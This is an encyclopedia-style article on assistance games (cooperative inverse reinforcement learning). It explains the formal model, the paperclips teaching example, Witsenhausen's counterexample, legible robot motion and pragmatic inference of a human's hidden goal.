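# Assistance games and shared control: how a human and an AI assistant coordinate when only the human knows the goal

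## What is an assistance game?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an assistant, such as a robot or a piece of software, work towards the same goal, but only the human knows at the start what the goal is. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the goal, and the assistant has to work out the goal, mostly by watching what the human does. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use the model to study how a machine could help a person whose goals nobody has programmed into it, and how a sensible person would behave towards such a machine.

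In a simple example, the human is a cook who has put a box of eggs on the counter, and the assistant is a helper who walks in without knowing what is for dinner. The dish is either pancakes (flour and eggs), an omelette (eggs and cheese) or cheese biscuits (flour and cheese). The helper can fetch one more ingredient, and the two succeed if the counter then holds both ingredients the dish needs. The eggs rule out biscuits, but the helper must still choose between flour and cheese. The right choice depends on why the cook picked the eggs first, and a cook who saw the helper coming may have picked them with the helper in mind.

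### The formal model

Most later work starts from the definition that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave. It has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | what stands on the counter |
| Aᴴ and Aᴬ | the actions open to the human and to the assistant | put out flour, eggs or cheese |
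| T | the transition rule: how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions | whatever a player puts out stays out |
| Θ | the set of possible goals; θ is the actual one | the three dishes |
| R | the shared reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1 if the two ingredients make the dish, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the prior: how likely each starting state and goal are | an empty counter, each dish one chance in three |
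| γ | the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 | irrelevant, since play ends after one round |

A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives now. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. The players try to maximize the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal, θ, from P₀. Both players know P₀ and see the starting state, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step, both players look at the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and the transition rule produces the next state. In the 2016 definition, the players choose simultaneously. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human move first and the assistant respond, as in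 the kitchen example.

The assistant earns the reward, but in the 2016 definition its choices can depend only on past states and actions. If it could see the reward after every step, it could often deduce the goal from the rewards alone. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does let the assistant see the reward, but in a different setting, where the human and the assistant play the game many times and the human's goal may change from one round to the next.

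The shared prior is a strong assumption. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that because both players know P₀, either can compute what the assistant should believe at any point under a given human policy. The human can therefore foresee how the assistant will interpret the human's next action, whereas a real cook has only a rough idea of what a helper expects.

Both players earn the same reward, but this does not mean that the assistant should want for itself what the human wants. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they desire coffee, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, but nobody wants the robot to desire coffee. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that the robot should instead watch the morning routine and, the next day, make the coffee while the person is still washing. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes the same point about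 software, where an assistant's actions should complement the user's and not merely predict or replace them.

### Policies, beliefs and equilibria

A policy is a rule that determines what a player does based on what they know. In the kitchen, the human's policy maps each dish to an ingredient, for example flour for pancakes, eggs for an omelette and cheese for biscuits. The assistant's policy maps the ingredient on the counter to the one the assistant adds. In longer games, a policy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

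The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible goals. The assistant revises this belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each goal by the probability that a human with that goal would have taken the observed action, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the human ignores the assistant and picks one of the two needed ingredients at random. The probability of picking eggs is then one half if the dish is pancakes or an omelette and zero if it is biscuits. After seeing the human pick eggs, the assistant therefore moves from a probability of one third for each dish to one half for pancakes, one half for an omelette and zero for biscuits. If the human instead follows the policy in the last paragraph, the assistant can conclude from the same choice that the dish is certainly an omelette. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it a distinctive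 feature of assistance games that what the assistant should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal.

People make mistakes, and an assistant that assumes every action is optimal will draw badly wrong conclusions from them. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected reward under a given goal and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is close to 0, the choice is almost random. As β grows, the modelled person increasingly picks the best action, or picks evenly among the best actions if several tie. If a useful ingredient is worth 1 and a useless one 0, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the useful one when β = 1, and about 20 times as likely when β = 3.

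A best response is a policy that earns the most reward given the other player's policy. Suppose the assistant adds eggs to flour, cheese to eggs and flour to cheese. The human's best response when making pancakes is to put out flour, because the assistant would add cheese to eggs. Two policies form an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) when each is a best response to the other. The optimal policy pair is the one with the highest expected reward. It is always an equilibrium, because if one player could increase the reward by changing only their own policy, the resulting pair would be better than the optimal one, which is impossible.

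Two policies can be in equilibrium without being the best pair. Suppose the assistant always adds eggs, while the human puts out cheese for an omelette and flour for either pancakes or biscuits. The biscuits always fail. The human cannot fix this by changing policy alone, because the assistant will still add eggs. The assistant gains nothing by changing alone, because a human who puts out flour is as likely to want pancakes as biscuits. The two policies are therefore in equilibrium and succeed two times in three, although a better pair would succeed every time.

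A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a planning problem in which a single agent sees the state of the world, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see part of the state and has to plan using a belief about it. Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant in the kitchen faces a POMDP. The dish is the part of the state that the assistant cannot see, and each ingredient the human puts out is evidence about the dish.

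### From hidden goals to assistance games

The first models of this kind were POMDPs. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the name hidden-goal MDP, and a 2014 journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, with the same title as the 2007 paper, developed the idea at length. The goals in these papers are everyday ones, such as which dish to cook or which computer folder to open. The person's policy "need not be optimal in any sense", and the assistant treats it as a fixed part of the environment.

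Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player, which makes the model a game. They regard this as essential for explaining why a person would bother to teach. A player who puts out eggs can consider what the assistant will infer from them, which a human with a fixed policy cannot do. They named the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goal from their behaviour, assuming that the person acts more or less optimally and as if unobserved.

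The name had changed by October 2019, when Rohin Shah reviewed Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* in his *Alignment Newsletter* and described a game "originally called a CIRL game but now called an assistance game". Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, explained the new name in a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, saying that the machines in the game "are designed to be of assistance to the humans". Usage still varies a little. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat the two terms as old and new names for the same thing, while Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, the "simplest base case". The distinction matters when the players have private information other than the goal.

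### Who knows what

In CIRL, only the goal is hidden from the assistant. Both players see the whole state and each other's actions, and both know how the world works. This assumption is also common outside CIRL. In *NOPA* (2023), for example, a helper in a simulated home must infer the goal, but both parties can see the whole home. The assumption suits settings where everything relevant is visible, such as a tidy kitchen.

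It suits a rescue robot less well, because the robot's control system may have information about which way the rubble allows it to move, while the remote operator has the overall plan. Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) designed the shared-control game for situations like this in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*. Two players take turns moving a single token from a starting state to a final state. Each player has a private transition function, which fixes the moves that player can make from each position and where they lead, and neither knows the other's. Both players can see where the token is, but only one knows where it has to go, and the definition does not require that player to be the human. The players share a reward, which can, for instance, favour arriving in few turns. Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a maze board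 game in which the two players see different walls. An assistant in such a game has to learn about the human's available moves as well as the destination, because a puzzling move by the human may reflect a wall that the assistant cannot see.

The widest of these models lets either player hold private facts about the world. In the kitchen, the assistant may have come from the pantry and know that the eggs there have gone off, while the human may know that a guest cannot eat cheese. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Besides the parts in the table above, its model has a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that says how likely each observation is, given the new state and both actions. Both players know the rules of the game, but each player's policy can draw only on that player's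 own observations and actions. Only the human knows the goal, but each player now has a reason to inform the other, and the assistant can also affect what the human sees. The definition covers games in which the human moves first, the assistant moves first or both move together. In a shared-control game, the players instead see the state but do not know all the rules.

### A common interest without a common plan

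Economists have long studied a related problem, the principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) wants profit, but an employee (the agent) has desires of their own, so the employer has to find a contract under which the employee's self-interest serves the firm. An assistance game needs no such contract, because the assistant's reward is the human's reward and neither player can gain at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in human agents to the agents' own desires, and misalignment in their model entirely to the difference in information between the human and the assistant.

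The model assumes that the assistant pursues the human's reward. Someone still has to build such an assistant, and Shah noted in his review that a system produced by learning may raise problems that choosing the right objective does not solve. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and he doubted that designing present systems as solutions to such games would by itself do much about the gravest risks from AI.

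Even with the premise granted, the players can fail. In the kitchen example, every ingredient belongs to two dishes. The human might put out flour for pancakes, eggs for an omelette and cheese for biscuits, or might put out eggs for pancakes, cheese for an omelette and flour for biscuits. The assistant can infer the dish under either policy, provided it assumes the policy the human is using. If the human follows one and the assistant expects the other, they fail every time. For example, the human wants pancakes and puts out eggs, and the assistant, expecting an omelette, adds cheese. Each player has 27 possible policies, which makes 729 pairs. Only two of those pairs always succeed, and the reward does not favour either one.

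A convention is a mapping from actions to meanings that both players follow, even though another mapping would have worked as well. If the players could talk before the human learned the goal, they could agree on one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal policy pair under this condition, as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly in advance. They add that finding this pair is not the same as "solving" the game, because a real assistant has to work with a partner whose policy it does not know. They leave that problem to future work. Emmons and colleagues note that a game may have several optimal pairs, because the players may have different ways to communicate.

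Ananthakrishnan and colleagues identify two difficulties. The players begin without a shared frame of reference, as the two kitchen conventions illustrate. Each action also both earns reward and reveals something about the goal. These can conflict, because the ingredient that is quickest to reach may leave the assistant most uncertain about the goal.

### Why the human may not simply say it

A cook can normally just say "pancakes". An assistance game can include speech by treating a spoken word as an action that doesn't change the world. Emmons and colleagues examine variants of their game with an added message channel that lets the sender share all their private information. Chen and colleagues include messages in their game from the start and use the "mute version", which has no messages, as a baseline for measuring how much communication helps.

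Often, though, the channel does not exist. A joystick, for example, transmits only movements. Where a channel does exist, using it takes time and effort. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, by Woodward and colleagues, starts from the observation that demonstrating a task to a machine takes considerable effort, while people convey their intentions to one another with little effort, partly without words, and keep doing so as they watch how the other responds. The human and the assistant may also lack a common language. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume this, so the two have to learn what each other's actions mean from repeated play.

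Some goals are also hard to put into words. Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that there is very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), by De Peuter and Kaski, addresses how an assistant can advise someone whose reward function it does not know. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that biology, training and upbringing limit how much people can convey about what they want at any one time.

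An assistant must still infer what a person wants when the person makes a spoken request. In his account of Russell's book, Shah gives the example of someone who asks a machine for a cup of coffee. The request makes sense only if the speaker believes there is reasonably priced coffee nearby. If there is none, the machine should come back and ask rather than travel hundreds of miles to fetch a cup.

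## How can an action carry a message?

Every action in an assistance game both changes the world and gives the assistant evidence about the goal. In the kitchen, both ingredients of a dish are equally useful, so the cook can put out whichever gives the helper more evidence and still make the same progress on the dish.

A pedagogic action is one the human chooses partly to inform the assistant about the goal. In most tasks, making the goal clear this way means giving up some immediate reward. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the assistant will do with the information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example small enough to work out exactly.

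### Paperclips and staples

A human and an assistant make office supplies. The hidden goal θ is a number between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, so a human with θ = 0.9 values a paperclip nine times as much as a staple. The assistant initially considers all values of θ equally likely. The human moves first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees them, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. The mixed batch is the largest, at 100 items, so it is the best choice when the human hardly prefers one item to the other.

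Two paperclips earn 2θ, two staples earn 2(1 − θ), and one of each earns 1. A human who ignores the assistant therefore makes paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and staples if it is below. Making one of each is a best choice only at exactly 0.5, where all three options tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour "demonstration by expert", in which the human takes the most rewarding action on each turn and disregards its effect on the assistant's belief.

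Now suppose the assistant expects an expert. Because the reward is linear in θ, the assistant needs only the average θ under its belief. If the human makes two paperclips, the assistant infers that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. At that average, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so it makes paperclips. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 staples if the human makes two staples. If the human makes one of each, the assistant infers that θ is 0.5. The mixed batch is then worth 50 and either pure batch 45, so it makes the mixed batch. The assistant's best response is therefore to make more of whatever the human made.

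A human who can foresee this faces a different choice, because each option now brings a large batch with it:

| Human makes | Assistant then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |

Making one of each is optimal when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). This holds when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. For someone acting alone, making one of each is optimal only when θ is exactly 0.5.

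At θ = 0.49, the expert makes two staples, which earn 1.02. The teaching choice, one of each, earns 1, which is 0.02 less. But the assistant responds to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making the mixed batch, worth 50. The teaching choice therefore raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

The assistant has no reason to change its policy when it learns that the human is teaching, so the two policies are in equilibrium. If the human chooses one of each, the assistant now infers that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the average is still 0.5. If the human chooses two paperclips, it infers that θ is above 51/92, with an average of about 0.78, and 90 paperclips are still the best reply.

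The gain is modest when averaged over all goals. The expert and the assistant that expects an expert earn 69 on average, and the equilibrium pair earns about 69.27, because only about a ninth of the values of θ fall in the range where the human's choice changes. More teaching would not help. Suppose the human made two staples in the lowest third of θ, one of each item in the middle third and two paperclips in the highest. The assistant would learn more about θ on average, but the pair would earn only about 68.1, less than with no teaching. At θ = 0.6, for example, this human makes one of each and the pair earns 51, when two paperclips would have led to 55.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction between their model and research on optimal teaching, which aims for efficient learning. In an assistance game, the human informs the assistant only as far as doing so raises the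 shared reward.

The example proves that, in some games, expert behaviour is not a best response to an assistant that expects expert behaviour. In symbols, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to a policy π. In the example, this happens for a minority of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes an expert demonstrator, but a system built on that assumption gives its users a reason to violate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues told designers to expect this from experienced users.

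### Teaching a simulated assistant to navigate

The same 2016 paper tested whether teaching would help in a larger problem, a grid map on which some areas were worth more than others. During the first half of the game, the human steered a robot while the assistant watched. The assistant then started from a random place and had to collect reward alone. The reward at each spot was a weighted sum of features, each a smooth bump around a centre that both players knew. Only the human knew the weights, which made up θ.

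No people took part. One simulated human was an expert, who maximized reward during the demonstration. The other, an instructive demonstrator, approximated the best response to the assistant. It chose the path with the highest value of

reward along the path − η × (mismatch)²,

where the mismatch is the distance between the features that the path visits and those that the assistant would expect from someone with that θ. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to be understood. In the example that the paper illustrates, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the assistant learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward, and the assistant's picture of the map came out much closer to the truth.

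Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both demonstrators on 500 random sets of weights, with 3 features and with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the assistant lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. They also measured how far the inferred rewards, and the behaviour these implied, were from the true ones. The instructive demonstrator did better on all three measures in both conditions. Its advantage on the two secondary measures was larger with 3 features, which the researchers took as a sign that fewer weights are easier to teach. The result supports the theorem in a setting where nobody could compute the exact equilibrium. However, the simulated human knew precisely how the assistant learned, which a real user would not.

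A follow-up experiment varied how rational the assistant assumed the human to be, using a parameter equivalent to β in the Boltzmann model. At zero, the assistant treats every path as random and learns nothing from it. At very high values, it expects only the perfect path for each goal. Many goals share the same perfect path, so the human can't show the assistant which of them is the right one. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. An assistant that allows for some imperfection can treat a path that is slightly better for one goal than for another as evidence for that goal, so the human has more signals to choose from.

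### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The idea that a move can also carry a message is much older than assistance games. It goes back to team decision theory, which studies decision makers who share an objective but have different information. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that showed how much such signalling can matter, even with only two moves.

A point starts at a random position on a line, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Two controllers move it in turn and try to bring it to zero. The first observes the position exactly, but moving the point adds a penalty of k² times the square of the shift. The second can move the point without penalty but observes its position only through random noise. Both controllers share the same total penalty, which is the first controller's penalty plus the square of the point's final distance from zero. In the standard benchmark,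 k is 0.2, the starting position has a standard deviation of 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

In many problems with normally distributed noise and squared costs, the best rules are linear, meaning that each controller responds in fixed proportion to what it observes, but linear rules do badly here. If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate the position through the noise, at an expected cost of 25/26, or about 0.9615. If the first removes the whole displacement, its effort costs 0.04 × 25 = 1. Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the best linear compromise costs 0.96, which is 0.16% less than leaving the first controller idle.

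A cruder rule does far better. The first controller moves every positive starting position to +4 and every negative one to −4, so the second controller needs only to determine the sign. It gets the sign wrong only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations. Zhu and Başar bound the effort at 0.3634 and the penalty for wrong signs at 0.0108, which makes the total less than 0.3742. The first controller sometimes pushes the point further from zero, as when it starts at 1, but this effort puts the point where the second controller can identify its position despite the noise.

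Witsenhausen's own two-level rule had a cost of about 0.404. Later researchers used numerical searches to reduce this by more than half. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, reported 0.166897, very close to the best known result, which a 2017 algorithm had produced. Nobody knows how much lower the cost can go. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) put the lowest known cost at about 0.167 and noted that this was 12.5 times the theoretical lower bound known at the time.

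The exact optimum at the benchmark values is still unknown, but a recent proof explains why it has been so hard to write down. In October 2026, Lu and Li's *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* established which values of k and of the starting spread make linear rules optimal. For a starting standard deviation of 5, linear rules are optimal only if k is at least about 1.98, nearly ten times the benchmark value. Below the boundary, no optimal rule for the first controller is "tame". Tame functions are a broad class that includes all polynomials and excludes functions that oscillate forever. Under an optimal rule below the boundary, the ratio of the new position to the old one does not approach a limit as the starting position grows. The proof rules out an exact tame formula, but leaves open how close a simple rule could come to the lowest cost.

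Zhu and Başar extended the problem to longer chains, in which each controller in the middle has to read its predecessor's signal and send its own in the same move. Their computations found three local optima for a chain of three controllers, even with linear rules. At their reference values, the optimum with the lowest cost was a relay in which the first two controllers shared the work. Its cost was 6.3% lower than that of not signalling.

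Witsenhausen's first controller conveys a fact about the world, while the human in an assistance game conveys a goal. The two controllers can also agree on their rules before the point appears, so the second can interpret +4. A person and a machine usually have to establish such a convention some other way.

### Do people teach through their actions?

People do change how they act when someone is meant to learn from watching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, describe two experiments on this, which they first presented in 2016. They began with a model in three layers. Someone who is merely doing a task follows the Boltzmann model. An observer watches the path j and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each reward function R is, on the assumption that the person is doing the task. Someone who is showing the task picks paths according to what that observer would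 conclude:

P(show path j, given R) ∝ P(observer infers R, given j)^α.

The larger α is, the more strongly the demonstrator favours the most telling path.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues told half of them where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other half to show a partner where it was and paid them according to how well the partner then did. People could reach one of the goals equally well by going up and then right or right and then up. Going up first made the goal clearer, because going right first looked for longer like a trip to another goal in the lower right corner. The researchers counted how often people took the clearer route to each of two goals, with three trials per goal. The average was 1.82 for people showing a partner and 1.05 for people simply going to the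 reward, even though both routes revealed the goal by the end.

On the way to the lower right corner, people who were showing also swerved more often than those who were doing (on 0.83 trials against 0.26), which the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that the people showing were trying to signal a direct move towards the corner.

The second experiment, with another 60 recruits, made the lesson harder. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took two points from the player. The demonstrators knew which colours were safe, and those in the showing group knew that a partner would use the lesson on a different grid. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available, and went back and forth between tiles. On average, the showing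 group returned 1.38 times to places they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group.

Ho and colleagues ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on these paths. Although the algorithm was not designed to learn from teaching, it recovered the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. This fits the theorem from the paperclips example, in which teaching helps even though the assistant is designed to learn from an expert simply doing the task. An assistant that interpreted the human's actions as teaching, which researchers call a pragmatic reading, might learn even more.

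However, the two groups in the tile task won about the same number of points, so people gave up almost no reward by taking detours. The human in the paperclips game has to give up some reward to teach. The instructions in the experiments also told people to show, and their partners did not respond during the demonstration. The results are good evidence that people can choose informative actions when asked, but weaker evidence that they will give up reward to do so unprompted in the middle of a shared task.

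### Legible motion

The same trade-off appears when the assistant has something to convey. A person working beside a robot arm often has to guess which object it is reaching for. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the target would expect, which is usually the most efficient path. It is legible if an observer who does not know the target can infer it quickly and confidently. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that when two targets are side by side, a straight reach is efficient but ambiguous, while a path that curves away early is longer but clearer.

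The usual model of the observer compares the path so far with the best path to each target. If the targets were equally likely at first, the probability of each is proportional to

exp(−[cost so far + cheapest way to finish] + [cheapest path from the start]).

The model considers a target less likely to be the goal when the movement looks like a detour on the way to it. Suppose there are two cups, and reaching either one directly takes 10 units of effort. Halfway along a straight reach to the cup on the right, the arm has used 5 units and needs 5 more, while switching to the left cup would take 6. The model gives the right cup a probability of 73%. If the arm swings out to the right instead, it might have used 5.2 units and need another 5.2, but reaching the left cup would now take 8. The probability of the right cup rises to 94%, and the whole reach takes 0.4 units more effort. A planner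 for legible motion looks for the path that keeps this probability high on average, giving more weight to the early moments, when the observer has seen the least of the movement.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) restricted how far a robot's path could stray from the expected one and tested the results on novices. More exaggeration made the target easier to infer up to a limit, beyond which people found the motion confusing and became less sure of the robot's goal. The simple model of the observer doesn't include this limit, so a planner that relies only on that model can exaggerate too much.

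Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the idea in a physical task. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to infer the colour and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and functional. Functional motion avoided collisions but could twist about on the way. All the movements took the same time, so a person could gain only by inferring the colour sooner. The key test was the third order, where the cups stood close together and far from the robot.

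Legible motion made collaboration smoother than predictable motion did, and predictable motion did better than functional motion. The researchers put functional motion at a disadvantage by deliberately choosing the least legible path from a small set for each reach, but this choice does not affect the advantage of legible over predictable motion. Participants also tended to rate whichever motion was easier to work with as the one they had expected, though this tendency disappeared in a follow-up study where they did not need to infer the target.

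Recent work applies legibility to machines that are unsure of the goal. In *shared autonomy*, a person and a machine control one device together, and the machine has to infer the person's target. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an assistant that moves a robot arm to reveal which target it has inferred, even if the arm has to start slightly off the direct path. The person can then see whether the assistant has understood, and stop steering once it has. This reduced the effort people put into the controls by 27% with a physical robot, compared with 47% in an earlier simulation study. The person and the assistant communicate through the same moving arm. The assistant uses the person's corrections as evidence about the target, and the person can see from the arm's path how the assistant has interpreted them.

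## How should the assistant read what the human does?

An assistant that sees a cook put out eggs has to assume something about how the cook chose them. Under a literal reading, it assumes the cook is pursuing the goal as if alone. Under a pragmatic reading, it assumes the cook chose the eggs with the assistant's interpretation in mind. The term comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the words. For example, someone who says that some of the guests have arrived usually means that others have not, although the sentence would still be true if they all had.

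A literal assistant doesn't consider that the human may be acting to teach it, even in games such as the paperclips example, where the human has a reason to teach. A pragmatic assistant does consider this, but it can misinterpret the human's actions when the human is not trying to teach.

### Four steps of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build the pragmatic reading in four steps. Below, a is the human's action, r is the assistant's reply, b(θ) is the assistant's belief before the action, and V(a, r; θ) is the total reward the two could expect after a and r if both knew the goal.

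A *literal human* acts as if alone and follows the Boltzmann model, where Q₀ is the reward the human could expect from working alone:

P₀(a, given θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ × Q₀(a; θ)).

A *literal assistant* expects this human and applies Bayes' rule:

b₁(θ, given a) ∝ P₀(a, given θ) × b(θ).

It then averages V over the new belief and picks each reply with a probability proportional to exp(βᴬ × average V).

A *pedagogic human* anticipates the literal assistant. This human values an action by the replies it is likely to bring:

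Q₂(a; θ) = Σᵣ P₁(r, given a) × V(a, r; θ),

P₂(a, given θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ × Q₂(a; θ)),

where P₁ is the literal assistant's probability of each reply.

A *pragmatic assistant* expects the pedagogic human:

b₃(θ, given a) ∝ P₂(a, given θ) × b(θ).

It chooses the reply with the highest average V under this belief. The pragmatic assistant is the only one of the four that has to exist. It simulates the other three to interpret what a real person does.

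### The limit on literal inference

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work through an example in which a human and an assistant build one of two shapes from four blocks. The human puts down the first block and the assistant puts the second on top of it. Both shapes include these two blocks, so the assistant still knows nothing about the goal. The human then places the third block and the assistant the fourth. The wide shape needs both of these at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1:

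| Human's block, then assistant's | Reward if the goal is wide | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the assistant's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape. A perfectly reliable literal human who wants the wide shape always places a side block. One who wants the tall shape needs both kinds of block and does not care which comes first, so this human places a side block half the time. After seeing a side block, the literal assistant's probability for the wide shape is

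b / [b + ½(1 − b)] = 2b / (1 + b).

The probability cannot rise above this value, because the human is already as reliable as possible. The side block would be weaker evidence if the human were less reliable. If b is 0.2, for example, the probability rises only to one third.

The assistant builds whichever shape it considers more likely, so it adds a second side block only if 2b/(1 + b) is above one half, which requires b to be above one third. If b is below one third, a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it. If the human places a side block, the assistant puts the last block on top. If the human places a top block, the assistant concludes that the goal is tall and adds a side block. Either way they build the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal assistant incorrigible in this situation, because no available action corrects its mistake. Lazarski's undergraduate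 thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), presented an earlier version of the result.

The limit also holds with more than two goals. For a perfectly reliable literal human, the assistant's belief in each goal that fits the action is proportional to b(θ)/n(θ), where n(θ) is the number of actions tied for best for that goal. The assistant can never become certain of a goal from an action that is also a best action for another goal.

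### How a pragmatic reading removes the limit

Suppose again that b is 0.2, and that the literal assistant is somewhat noisy, with βᴬ = 1. After a side block, it gives the wide shape a probability of one third and adds another side block about 34% of the time. After a top block, it is sure the goal is tall, but still mistakenly adds another top block about 12% of the time.

A pedagogic human who wants the wide shape can therefore expect 0.68 from a side block and −0.24 from a top block. One who wants the tall shape can expect 1.32 from a side block and 1.76 from a top block. The better block now depends on the goal, so if the human reliably picks it, a pragmatic assistant can infer the wide shape from a side block and the tall shape from a top block, whatever the prior. The pair then earns 2 for either goal.

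The pragmatic assistant always replies with a side block, which completes the wide shape if the human placed a side block and the tall shape if the human placed a top block. The human's block alone therefore decides which shape they build. When b is above one third, the literal assistant acts the same way, and the two readings differ only in how confident they make the assistant.

The calculation works only if the imagined literal assistant is noisy. If it never made mistakes, it would always complete the tall shape for any b below one third. With either block, a human who wanted the wide shape would earn 0 and one who wanted the tall shape would earn 2. Neither would have a reason to prefer one block, so the choice would not reveal the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by giving the imagined assistant a finite βᴬ, although the real assistant always chooses the reply it considers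 best. Too much noise also weakens the signal, because someone who wants the tall shape gains nothing from choosing a top block if the assistant will reply at random.

The human also has to be reliable enough to act on small differences in expected reward. With b = 0.2 and βᴬ = 1, a human with βᴴ = 1 acts so erratically that after a side block, the pragmatic assistant gives the wide shape a probability of only 31%, too low to change its reply. At βᴴ = 5 the probability is 71%. If the imagined assistant is more precise, with βᴬ = 5, the human needs a βᴴ of about 32 to bring the probability to nearly the same level. The required reliability grows exponentially with βᴬ when b is below one third.

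People may not need this calculation to choose the right block. A top block fits only the tall shape, so choosing it signals more clearly that the person wants that shape. Ho and colleagues found that people often choose the clearer of two equally good routes when they are showing someone a goal. It is not yet known whether people would do this in the block game, because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by computing beliefs for this two-shape task with different priors and levels of reliability.

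### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that four steps lead to the best pair of policies in a class of games they call action-separable, though not in every game. Such a game meets two conditions. First, no action is among the pedagogic human's best actions for more than one goal. Second, after the human signals the goal with any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

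In these games, one round of best responses, starting from the literal pair, reaches an optimal equilibrium. A perfectly reliable pedagogic human's action identifies the goal, so the assistant can then act as if it had always known it. The resulting pair earns the full-information reward for every goal. No other pair can earn more, so this pair is optimal and therefore an equilibrium.

The procedure takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of assistant actions. The block example has two of each, so there are eight combinations to check. In a longer game, the players also need to know what each pair of actions would be worth if the goal were known. Computing those values takes additional time because it requires solving an ordinary planning problem for each goal.

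The conditions exclude many games. The human must have a separate action for each goal, but the paperclips game has infinitely many goals and only three opening moves. Teaching in that game can also reduce immediate reward.

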